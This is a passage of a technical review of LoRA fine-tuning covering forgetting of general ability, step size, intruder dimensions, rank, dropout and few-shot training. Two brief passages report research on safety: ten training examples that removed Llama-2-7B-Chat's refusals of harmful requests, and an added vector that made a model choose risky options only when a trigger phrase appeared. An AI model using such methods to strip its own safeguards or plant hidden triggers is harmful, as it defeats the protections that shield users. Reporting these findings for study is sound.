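By contrast, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) found in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* that general ability did not fall on average. They trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B for one epoch to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. Accuracy on 10,000 new headlines rose from 77.3% to between 80.0% and 80.7% in their five best settings.

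| Test (% correct) | Base model | Five best LoRA settings |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 62.2 | 62.5 to 62.8 |
| Instruction following | 84.3 | 84.3 to 84.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 52.7 | 53.0 to 54.5 |

Ashkboos and colleagues searched a grid of 432 training runs and kept only the five settings that beat the base model on every test, including the general ones. The scores of those five don't show how much general ability an ordinary LoRA run loses, because the search excluded the settings that lost it. They do show that a developer willing to search can find settings with no measurable loss, at least for this task.

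Some settings may also have passed or failed by luck. The science test has only 198 questions, and the unchanged base model scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5% on three runs.

Another experiment in the paper is less open to this objection. It reused the successful settings to train adapters on a larger model's written reasoning as well as on the labels. For each of the five settings, the paper reports results for all six weightings tried between the two in the loss. In three of the settings, instruction following ranged from 82.6% to 85.0% and general knowledge from 62.3% to 63.9%. In a fourth, with a higher α of 16, instruction following fell to 82.2% under one weighting. That is about two points below the base model, a small loss given that the reasoning averaged 474 tokens per headline. Good settings seem to carry over to a somewhat different kind of training text.

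Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, reach a similar conclusion, mainly from full fine-tuning (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on 10,100 medical calculations, such as working out a patient's stroke risk from a note. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. Raising the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-6 increased the models' average score on the medical task from 53.4% to 55.8%, but lowered their general ability from 69.2% to 38.1%. They note that many earlier papers reporting severe forgetting had used rates of 5e-6 or 2e-5.

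Their LoRA results are harder to use. The adapters barely learned the medical task, averaging only 18.1% and 26.6% at the same two rates. On the two Qwen models, they kept much more general ability than full fine-tuning did at the higher rate, but they may have forgotten little because they learned little. On the third model, Google's Gemma3-4B, LoRA's general score was 12.4% at both rates, although the target score rose from 22.3% to 38.6%. Identical scores at different rates look more like a fault in training or scoring than ordinary forgetting.

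### How big is each step?

A learning rate alone is a poor way to compare adapters, because LoRA multiplies its update by α/r. Most of these studies use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each gradient so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's original size. A change of that size in B then changes the layer's weights in proportion to

effective step size = α × learning rate / r

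For Riemer and colleagues, this quantity is 64 × 0.0001 / 32, or 2e-4. For three of the five best settings of Ashkboos and colleagues, it is 8 × 0.00005 / 32, or 1.25e-5, which is 16 times smaller. For the other two, it is 2.5e-5. Ashkboos and colleagues report that this quantity seemed to determine which runs succeeded. Both groups used rank 32, so their values are fairly comparable. Comparisons across different ranks are rougher, because at a higher rank more columns of B change at once.

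The table below adds two other sets of runs and one experiment from *When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026), which trained LoRA on Qwen3-4B as a baseline for its own method.

| LoRA runs | Training data | Effective step size | Change in general scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, supervised, rank 8 | 23,000 or 50,000 examples | 4e-4 | −25.0 to −7.8 |
| Riemer and colleagues | 1,000 examples | 2e-4 | −20.9 to −9.3 |
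| Hou and Wang, rank 32 | 1,000 examples | 2e-4 | −1.9 to +1.3 on each test |
| Huang and colleagues, reinforcement, rank 8 | 200 steps | 2e-5 | −4.2 to +1.3 |
| Ashkboos and colleagues, three of the best settings | 200,000 examples | 1.25e-5 | 0.0 to +1.2 on each test |

The supervised mathematics runs in the first row used four epochs over 50,000 problems, and the headline runs in the last row used one epoch over 200,000 headlines. Both come to about 780 steps of 256 examples, but the effective step size differs by a factor of 32. So the size of the dataset doesn't explain why one group lost much general ability and the other lost none. The models, target tasks and tests also differ, and those differences could matter as much as the step size.

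Changing only the learning rate is a better test. Hou and Wang did this with Qwen3-8B, using one random seed and training rank-64 adapters on 10,000 news articles to name each article's topic. The three general tests were LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and two others covering medicine and school science.

| Learning rate | News topics | LegalBench | Medicine | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
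| Base model | 79.5 | 71.9 | 55.5 | 89.8 |
| 1e-4 | 90.3 | 44.7 | 57.9 | 90.5 |
| 1e-5 | 87.0 | 61.1 | 57.3 | 89.7 |
| 1e-6 | 82.2 | 68.5 | 53.6 | 89.5 |

A lower learning rate protected legal reasoning, but the adapter also learned less. Lowering the rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5 recovered 16.4 points on LegalBench and lost 3.3 on the target, which most developers would accept. Lowering it again to 1e-6 recovered another 7.4 points on LegalBench and lost another 4.8 on the target. No rate kept the full gain on the target while avoiding the loss on LegalBench. At the highest rate, the medicine and science scores rose slightly, so a developer who had tested only those two would have seen no forgetting.

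Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why smaller steps help. Suppose training must lower the loss on the target data by a fixed amount Δ. Under their assumptions, the loss on general text rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²h

where h is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Making h smaller shrinks only the second term. The first remains, so the bound allows some forgetting however small the steps are. It is only an upper limit, and an actual run may lose much less.

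### Why step size can't be the whole explanation

The third row of the effective-step table is hard to explain by step size alone. Hou and Wang used the same number of examples, rank and effective step size as Riemer and colleagues. Training on 1,000 news articles raised topic accuracy from 85.1% to 90.2% and changed no general score by more than two points. Training on 1,000 medical questions gave similar results. Both results are averages over three random seeds.

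One difference is what the adapters learned to write. In the news and medical tasks the right answer is a topic or one of four options, whereas Riemer and colleagues trained on free text, such as empathetic replies and headlines. Lin and colleagues give a reason to expect this to matter. By their analysis, the largest safe step varies inversely with the square root of the number of "hard" tokens in each training example, which are tokens the model considers improbable. Four times as many hard tokens would halve the safe step. A conversational reply contains more hard tokens than a one-word label because many different replies would be plausible.

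The researchers tested this on 49,000 pairs of shopping searches and products. When the model learned only the label, a learning rate of 5e-6 worked about as well as 1e-6. When it also had to reproduce written reasoning, the lower rate was clearly better. Their remedy, based on the same idea, gives hard tokens less weight in the loss. On the medical calculations at 5e-6, it raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the target score by 1.7 points.

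Training on short answers can still reduce general ability, however. The adapter that lost 27 points on LegalBench had also learned only to name news topics. It had a larger base model, twice the rank and ten times as many training examples as the Qwen3-4B runs, which were not tested on LegalBench. Any of these differences could explain the different result.

The measured loss may depend as much on the choice of tests as on the training text. Riemer and colleagues included instruction following in their average, but Hou and Wang did not. An adapter that has learned to turn every article into a headline seems likely to do badly when a prompt asks for three paragraphs without commas, yet it might still answer multiple-choice science questions correctly.

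### What this means for a few dozen examples

None of these studies trained an adapter on fewer than 1,000 examples, and what they suggest about the 32-ticket sorter points in both directions.

Even with a small dataset, the adapter moves away from the base model if training continues for long enough. One pass through 1,000 examples takes 125 steps, which would be about 31 passes through 32 tickets. The LoRA baseline in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* trains for 1,000 steps, or eight passes through 1,000 examples. If forgetting depends mainly on the size and number of steps, a few-shot run at a learning rate of 2e-4 could lose as much general ability as a small-data run, or even more, because the same few tickets would push the weights in much the same direction each time.

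But the ticket sorter learns to produce a one-word label, so its task is more like Hou and Wang's news classification than Riemer and colleagues' writing tasks. Its training could also stop after a few dozen steps. Under those conditions, a loss of a few points seems more likely than a loss of fifteen, though nobody in these studies measured the loss in such a case.

Averages may also hide bad runs. When Hou and Wang trained rank-64 adapters on 1,000 news articles, the adapters averaged 56.7% on a programming test over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. The base model scored 66.8%. One run probably lost a great deal while the others lost little. A company usually trains and keeps one adapter, so it should test that adapter rather than rely on a published average.

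## Why does knowledge in the frozen weights fail to reach the answer?

The frozen weights still store the base model's knowledge, but the adapter changes the calculation that uses them to produce an answer. It can distort the input that a later frozen layer needs to retrieve a fact, or outweigh a retrieved fact when the model produces its output. Sometimes the model can still work out the right answer but gives it in a form that the test rejects.

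### A rank-one adapter, step by step

Take the smallest possible LoRA adapter, with rank 1, in one layer of the ticket sorter. A is a single row and B a single column, so the adapter adds this vector to the layer's output:

u(v·x)

Here x is the layer's input, v is a direction of length 1 that comes from A, and u is a vector that comes from B and includes the LoRA scaling. v·x measures how far x points along v. For an input of length 1 that lies exactly along v, the adapter adds u to the layer's output. For an unrelated input with v·x = 0.3, it still adds 0.3u, a smaller change in the same direction.

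Like any LoRA adapter, this one has no mechanism for detecting whether the input is a ticket. The loss also doesn't penalize a nonzero v·x for contracts, because it is computed only on tickets.

Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the push stays in that vector and also becomes part of the input to later layers. At the end, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the running vector with a stored vector for that token. For a small push, the score of token t changes by about

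(v·x)(wₜ · Ju)

where wₜ is the token's stored vector and J is a matrix describing what the later layers do to a small change in the running vector. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

Suppose the full push raises the score of "technical" by 10 and leaves other tokens' scores unchanged. On a technical ticket that lies along v, the base model scores "This" at 7 and "technical" at 2. On a contract with v·x = 0.3, it scores "The" at 6, "This" at 5 and "technical" at 1. The table gives the probability that the reply starts with "technical", counting only the tokens listed here for each input.

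| Update | Technical ticket | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| u | 99.3% | 9.0% |
| 2u | over 99.9% | 66.5% |

Doubling the update has little effect on the ticket, which the adapter already handled, but it makes "technical" the most likely reply to the contract. The frozen layers still give "The" a score of 6 and "This" a score of 5, but "technical" now scores 7.

The adapted model misclassifies the chargeback ticket in the same way. Suppose the base model uses its knowledge of card payments to score "billing" 3 points above "technical", and the words "app" and "crashed" give the ticket v·x = 0.5. The adapter then adds 5 points to "technical", which wins by 2.

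Real models also rescale the running vector to a fixed length before scoring tokens, a step called normalisation. If the part that carries a fact has length 1 and the adapter adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, the total length is √10. Scaling the total back to 1 shrinks the fact's part to about 0.32, so its influence on the scores falls by about two thirds.

### Do unrelated inputs really share a direction?

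An overlap of 0.3 would be very high for two random directions, which typically overlap by about 0.016 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But inputs inside a language model have a lot in common. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, built this into a miniature model of factual recall, where each input is

k = √α μ + √(1−α) e

All facts share the direction μ, while e is specific to each fact, so any two inputs overlap by about α (not the LoRA scaling constant). When the miniature model learns new facts, the representations of all the old ones move together at a speed proportional to α. The model stops recalling old facts whose answers differ from those the new facts share. When α is zero, the sudden collapse does not occur.

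Trained adapters show a similar pattern. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-64 adapter in a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options. They recorded the vectors it added on the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line, although the adapter could have used 64 independent directions. The comparison ignored the vectors' lengths and signs, so it doesn't show that they were as long, or pointed the same way, on the Trafalgar passage as on the training example.

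Wang, Engels and colleagues also replaced the adapter with one fixed vector derived from its output. On a task about identifying a hidden function, this reproduced much of the adapter's effect in early layers, though less reliably. The shared direction is therefore a cause of the new behaviour in this task. They chose tasks known for surprisingly broad generalisation, so an adapter trained to sort tickets might rely less on a single direction.

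The later frozen layers can sometimes make the effect of an added vector depend on the prompt. In another of their experiments, a fixed vector added to the last token made the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. J in the formula above depends on the input, so the same vector can change the output substantially for one prompt and only slightly for another. But training on tickets doesn't reward the adapter for finding such a vector.

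Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, shifts its activations in a common direction on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations over the first few tokens. That average pointed towards words from the training subject.

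They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along this direction with the base model's. Loss on the training subject rose in all three models tested, while loss on general text fell in two of them. In the third, a Gemma model, fine-tuning had changed the internal representations so much that the test on general text was inconclusive. The main runs used 40,000 training texts. With fewer texts, the push was weaker and the models learned the false facts less well.

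### Intruder dimensions

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces like the one above, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used it in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* to compare weight matrices before and after training. They took the ten strongest pieces of each trained matrix and measured the cosine similarity between each piece's direction and every direction in the original matrix. They called a piece an intruder dimension if its highest similarity was below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

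LoRA created many intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning created almost none, even with looser thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Xie and Alanwar (2026) suggest in *The Intruder Threshold* that LoRA creates them because it has to concentrate its change in at most r directions. Full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 350 to 390 directions in their two models, so none was strong enough to stand out.

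Models with more intruders also forgot more. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, at several learning rates and checked them after each pass through the data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the rise in loss on pretraining text was 0.971 for RoBERTa-base and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. Higher learning rates and longer training increase both, so the correlations can't show that intruders cause forgetting.

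A direct intervention gives better evidence. It multiplied the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor below 1 and left the rest of the trained matrix alone. The table shows the percentage changes in target-task accuracy and then in forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text. A forgetting value of −33.2 means that about a third of that rise disappeared. QQP is a test of whether two questions mean the same thing.

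| Model, training data, rank | Factor 0.7 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP, 8 | 0.0 / −33.2 | −0.6 / −45.0 | −1.6 / −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, 1 | −0.6 / −11.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −8.3 / −14.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −6.6 / −40.4 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | +1.8 / −25.2 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, code, 64 | +0.3 / −4.3 | −3.3 / −8.3 | −5.0 / −12.7 |

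Shrinking the intruders modestly usually reduced target accuracy only slightly, and on QQP it caused no loss. At rank 16 in mathematics, however, shrinking the intruder to 0.3 of its strength lowered target accuracy by 15%, so that intruder also carried part of the skill. In the RoBERTa models, a control that shrank an original piece of similar strength made forgetting worse. Intruders therefore caused part of the forgetting in these models.

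Intruders can't be the whole cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA in most of the same comparisons while creating almost no intruders. The training sets were also very large, and the Llama adapters came from Biderman and colleagues' instruction training, described earlier. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on smaller parts of MNLI, rank-8 adapters had fewer intruders, but rank-1 adapters had about as many as before. By extrapolation, an adapter trained on 32 tickets may create few intruders, but many passes through the tickets could change that.

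Xie and Alanwar worked out when an intruder should appear. Their formula is

s* = θ / (γ σ₁(BA))

where γ is the LoRA scaling, σ₁(BA) is the strength of the strongest piece of BA, and θ is a critical strength calculated from the original matrix alone. If s* is 2, the trained update would have to double before an intruder appeared. If it is below 1, the update has already passed the threshold. On 18 adapters, most of them trained for 1,000 steps of 64 examples, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value in 82% of layers.

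Strengthening an adapter on Mistral-7B only in the layers predicted to be past the threshold raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.9 to 9,340. An equally large update confined to the other layers raised it to 39. On Qwen and Llama models, the corresponding difference was only about 1.5-fold. These tests strengthened the adapters to twice their trained size in Mistral and four times in Qwen, so they are better evidence of where damage starts under stress than of what an ordinary adapter does.

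At normal strength, the size of the update seemed to matter more than its location. Limiting the Mistral update layer by layer cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77, but a uniform limit of equal strength worked about as well. Halving the learning rate cut the rise to 1.12.

### Hidden or erased?

It is unclear whether the adapted model still uses the base model's knowledge internally while the adapter is on. Weakening the adapter often restores general ability, as a later section explains, so the knowledge is recoverable. This does not show where in the computation the adapter blocks it.

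The idea that fine-tuning hides abilities is older than most of this work. Palit and colleagues credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. Later studies tested this idea in models whose own weights had changed, so the knowledge could have disappeared.

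Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts had survived, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was near 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and 96% when they retrained the model from the end of training on the new people. The retraining couldn't have taught the model facts about people it didn't cover, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

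In another experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent. Ten passes over these examples cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. These taught refusal directly, so this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the biographies, but it shows how few examples can switch a trained behaviour off and on.

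The closest match to the rank-one example comes from Palit and colleagues' work on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. When they taught it new facts, its recall of old ones fell. Removing the strongest rank-one piece of the total change in each weight matrix restored recall of most of the lost facts, while removing a random piece of the same size made no difference. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones than the unedited model had.

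Further training partly restored the old facts when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly chosen employers and home cities, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues' explanation is that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common push stays useful and training never removes it. A ticket's content also predicts its label, so by the same reasoning a ticket sorter probably wouldn't recover through further training alone.

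Knowledge that no longer shows in a model's output can eventually erode. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on English and French, then on English alone. The model's French output almost disappeared well before step 100 of the English-only training, but its internal ability to distinguish coherent from shuffled French faded only after about 100 steps. Until then, the model recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data, but afterwards recovery was much harder.

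They explain the delay by how the weights move. Adam, like AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at a time, so steps in a consistent direction add up to about ηt after t steps, while random steps add up to only about η√t. A new habit needs consistent movement, so it forms in a time proportional to 1/η. Knowledge erodes through random movement, which takes a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time before French disappears from the output and quadruple the time before the model loses its knowledge of French. Runs on an artificial grammar at three learning rates matched both predictions.

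Luo and colleagues also changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of words that were already very unlikely. Erosion continued at the same pace, which supports the idea that random movement causes it. In a LoRA run only A and B can drift, but long training could still distort what the later frozen layers receive. This is an inference, because Luo and colleagues trained all the weights.

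### When only the form of the answer has changed

A model that has learned to reply with only a label can fail a test without losing any of the knowledge the test covers. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) tested this with full fine-tuning of mT5, a 13-billion-weight model, on RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 sentence pairs labelled "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of the model's replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each prompt included an example of a proper answer. After 500 steps, over 99% of its English-to-German translations were also "True" or "False".

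To see when the model learned this format, they compared the gradients from correct labels with those from shuffled labels, which can teach the model only that the answer must be "True" or "False". The cosine similarity between the two was near 1 at the start of training and had fallen to around 0.2 by step 400, so the model learned the form of the answer first and the task afterwards. They also trained a removable prompt to absorb the format before fine-tuning the model itself, and the model then lost much less of its ability on other tasks. This is evidence that learning the format contributes to the losses, at least in this model.

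Scoring can exaggerate the effect of format in either direction. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) point out in *RE-Adapt* that strict matching marks a correct answer wrong if the model puts it in a full sentence, so they gave credit whenever the reference answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This would count a wordy model's correct answers, but it would still mark a model wrong for replying "billing" to a trivia question.

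A better check for an adapted classifier is a multiple-choice test scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option, because the model doesn't have to write anything. Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 Mistral adapter lost 9.2 points on the everyday-scenes test scored this way, so unreadable replies can't explain the drop. They also can't explain the rise in loss on ordinary text in the intruder experiments. The form of the reply is still a likely explanation for why Huang and colleagues' supervised Llama adapter scored far below guessing on a two-option test.

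Instruction-following tests are different because they measure the ability to produce the requested form. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general scores fell by an average of 33.2 points after supervised fine-tuning, and it lists instruction following among the lost abilities.

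## Which choices before and during training reduce overfitting?

Before training, a developer can decide whether to train an adapter at all and which examples to include. The number of steps, the rank, dropout and the starting weights also affect how much the adapter memorises. Few researchers have tested these choices with only a few dozen examples, and the gains they report are often smaller than the uncertainty in a score on 32 validation tickets.

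### Examples in the prompt or in an adapter

The company could put its 32 labelled tickets in the prompt instead of training on them. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach, called in-context learning, with full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA on Gemma 3 4B, giving each method the same 64 or 128 examples on 13 tasks.

The best method depended on the task. On planning puzzles, such as working out how to rearrange a stack of blocks, both kinds of training clearly did better than putting examples in the prompt. On grammatical labelling, putting examples in the prompt was best with 64 examples, but training did almost as well with 128. Accuracy at naming each word's part of speech rose from 83.5% with one example in the prompt to 89.4% with 128. On trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science, extra examples made little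 difference with any method.

The study also tracked general knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the model answers from memory. Full fine-tuning on 64 part-of-speech examples reduced the Natural Questions score to zero, and the model began labelling the words of other tasks' instructions instead of following them. With the LoRA adapter, the score stayed stable at 64 examples but fell below 20% at 512 examples, starting to decline at around step 400. LoRA also failed to learn the labelling task from 16 or fewer examples.

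These are single runs, without dropout or early stopping, and LoRA's learning rate was 0.005, far higher than in most of the studies described earlier. If the decline depends more on the number of steps than on the number of examples, a long run on 32 tickets could plausibly cause the same decline.

Putting examples in the prompt also has limits. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), four examples in the prompt raised the average score of 18 models by 0.30 on adopting a trait, 0.60 on applying a transformation and 0.02 on using a 26-word lookup table, although the prompt contained the whole table. Training a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 160 answers raised the same scores by 0.57, 0.94 and 0.87. The adapter had 40 times as many examples, so this comparison doesn't show which method works better when both use 32.

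Sorting tickets is more like the labelling tasks than the planning puzzles, which favours putting the examples in the prompt. An adapter makes more sense if the examples are long, or if the company handles so many tickets that rereading the examples for each one is expensive.

### A classifier that needs no gradient training

Another option is to leave the model frozen and fit an ordinary statistical classifier to its internal representations. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* tests this on RoBERTa-large. The method inserts each text into several fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "It was ___", and records the model's representations and its scores for words that could fill the blank. It then uses formulas to compute the classifier's weights directly from the labelled examples, so there is no learning rate or number of steps to choose, and rerunning it on the same examples gives the same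 classifier.

The table gives the percent accuracy of sorting film reviews into two classes, the closest match to the ticket sorter. Prompt-based fine-tuning trains every weight of the model, but it also presents the task as a sentence with a blank to fill in.

| Training examples | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, computed classifier | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 93.0 |
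| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 89.9 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 94.0 |

With 32 training examples, LoRA was almost ten points behind the computed classifier, but it had nearly caught up by 512. The columns differ in validation data as well as training data, because each method's settings were chosen on 32 validation examples in the first column and 1,024 in the others.

LoRA's results also varied much more between runs than the computed classifier's. With 16 labels per class, LoRA's standard deviation over five runs was 3.6 points on these reviews, 6.0 on a second set of film reviews and 4.8 on product reviews, compared with 0.7, 2.0 and 1.8 for the computed classifier. Each run used a different sample of examples, so these figures include variation from both the choice of examples and the randomness of training.

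Across the 11 datasets used to develop the method, the computed classifier averaged 90.0% and LoRA averaged 86.2%. On six datasets kept out of development, the computed classifier averaged 63.8% and LoRA 61.3%, but this lead was too uncertain to pass the test the researchers had chosen in advance. LoRA was better at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, scoring 66.4% to the computed classifier's 61.2%, but always giving the more common answer would have scored 69.1%. The computed classifier runs the model 17 times for each prediction.

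Prompt-based fine-tuning averaged 90.5% on the 11 development datasets, although it trains far more weights than LoRA. It probably did well because the model fills in the blank with words such as "great" and "terrible", which it already associates with good and bad reviews. An adapter for the ticket sorter can get the same advantage if the prompt describes the two categories and asks for one of their names. LoRA may therefore do better on a modern chat model with a clear prompt than its weak few-shot scores on RoBERTa suggest, though these experiments don't test that.

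### How many steps, and how large?

Bohnet and colleagues' adapters labeled every training example correctly after 200 steps, whether they had 8 examples or 128. For 32 tickets in batches of eight, 200 steps would be 50 passes through the data. The LoRA runs that Subedi and colleagues trained for only 15 steps barely learned their tasks. A developer could reasonably start by checking held-out performance periodically between a few dozen and a few hundred steps. The right number of steps also depends on the effective step size, described earlier.

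Recommended epoch counts don't transfer well to tiny datasets. *asLLR* (2025), which describes a system for ranking car-sales leads, recommends a single epoch because more training lowered performance. With 32 tickets and a batch size of eight, one epoch is only four training steps.

Training loss is not a reliable signal of when to stop training. Li and colleagues note that LoRA often reaches zero training loss when people adapt 7-billion-weight models to GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Early stopping instead keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the adapter) that does best on held-out examples. A later section covers the problems early stopping can't fix.

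Choosing the learning rate on validation data can help more than changing the training method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on detecting unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds for each. When the researchers chose both learning rates on validation data, LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.9 points and its standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.0 points to 0.65. The comparison had been inconclusive before, but LoRA now scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which met the researchers' criterion for equivalence.

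### Does a lower rank help?

Lowering an adapter's rank gives it less room to memorise but may not reduce overfitting. When Bohnet and colleagues trained adapters on 8 to 128 examples for 200 steps, test accuracy rose with rank, even though every adapter fitted its training examples perfectly. With 128 examples, ranks above 8 added little. In the arithmetic test by Xu and colleagues, the rank-1 adapter was also the worst on new questions.

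In another of their experiments, rank mainly changed how quickly the adapter learned. The rank 4 and rank 16 adapters peaked at 82.5% and 83.3% accuracy by step 800, and the rank 1 adapter reached 83.4% after 3,000 steps. A developer who compares ranks at a fixed number of steps may therefore be comparing adapters at different stages of training.

*asLLR* reports that higher ranks generally helped on its task but very large ones risked overfitting. For a few dozen tickets, a rank of about 4 to 16 seems a reasonable start, and it is probably not worth using such a small validation set to search for a better one.

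### Dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of the numbers inside a network to zero at each training step and scales up the rest, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for LoRA. At each step it zeroes random columns of A, which makes the adapter ignore parts of its input, and random rows of B, which leaves parts of the layer's output unadapted. If it zeroes each column and row with probability p, an entry of BA survives with probability (1−p)², which is one quarter at p = 0.5.

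At each training step, the method averages the loss over several masks, which are random patterns of zeros. After training, it averages the model's predictions over several masks. Both kinds of averaging make it slower than ordinary LoRA.

On GLUE, the method raised the average score of rank-8 LoRA from 88.5 to 89.5 over five seeds. The largest gain, from 85.2% to 88.1%, was on the smallest dataset, RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples. On MNLI, which has 392,000, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The method also reduced overconfidence. On RTE, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 14.5 points to 9.9. The researchers tuned the dropout settings but took LoRA's settings from earlier work, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

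Huang and Balestriero (2024), in *ALLoRA*, argue that dropout mostly adds noise in short training runs. They analyse a slightly different form, which drops some of the r numbers passed from A to B. In a simple linear model, averaging over all possible masks is equivalent to adding this penalty to the loss:

p/(1−p) · Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²

Here p is the dropout rate, and uᵢ is the output that the i-th row of A and the i-th column of B together contribute on the training inputs. The penalty discourages large contributions. Its factor grows with p, from about 0.05 at p = 0.05 to 1 at p = 0.5.

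Training draws new random dropout masks at each step instead of averaging over all of them. The expected gap between the mean loss over N draws and the mean over all masks is at most the standard deviation of the loss across masks divided by √N, so halving this limit takes four times as many steps. Dropout also penalises B, but not A, from the first step, which slows B's growth away from zero.

In a small image classifier that they adapted with 512 images, this noise did the most harm after a few hundred steps, about the length of many few-shot runs. They then trained LoRA adapters on the language model Qwen2-0.5B to predict people's occupations from descriptions, using a dataset of several hundred thousand biographies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

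| Dropout rate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 epochs | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| After 10 epochs | 78.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Best epoch | 79.8 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 80.7 |

High dropout rates lowered scores by less than a point after three epochs and raised them by nearly three points after ten. Much of that later gain came from the adapter without dropout getting worse after its sixth epoch. If its training had stopped at its best epoch, it would have been only a point behind the adapters with high dropout.

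Huang and Balestriero's method, ALLoRA, removes dropout and the LoRA scaling. It gives each row of BA a learning rate that is high while the row is near zero and falls as the row grows. It beat LoRA by 0.3 points on average. Adding 5% dropout to ALLoRA changed its accuracy by only 0.06 points.

Later tests don't settle the question for small datasets. *FedLoDrop* (2025) reports that moderate dropout helped RoBERTa-large on GLUE, but that the average score had begun to fall by the time the dropout rate reached 0.3. It also split training across several devices. On the sales-leads task in *asLLR*, low and high rates both beat intermediate ones, but this pattern could easily be noise in a single experiment. In *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025), a rate of 0.5 matched or improved the accuracy of a small model of brain recordings, usually by more at higher ranks.

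A few-shot run has few training steps but passes through the data many times. The repeated passes encourage memorisation, yet even a thousand steps may be too few for the noise from dropout masks to average out. Huang and Balestriero's table compares short and long training only on a large dataset, where steps and passes increase together, so it cannot separate their effects. None of these studies tested dropout on a few dozen examples, so a low rate such as 0.05, or no dropout, is a reasonable default.

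### Where the adapter starts

Because B starts at zero, A barely changes at first, which matters most in a short run. According to Li and colleagues, theory suggests that a good starting point should align with the directions of the best possible update. PivotLoRA, described earlier, takes its starting directions from the training examples.

A handful of examples may misrepresent those directions. *LoRA-DA* (2025) describes a starting point chosen to balance the error from the distance between the fine-tuned model and the ideal one against the uncertainty from having only a sample of the data. The uncertainty should matter more as the dataset shrinks.

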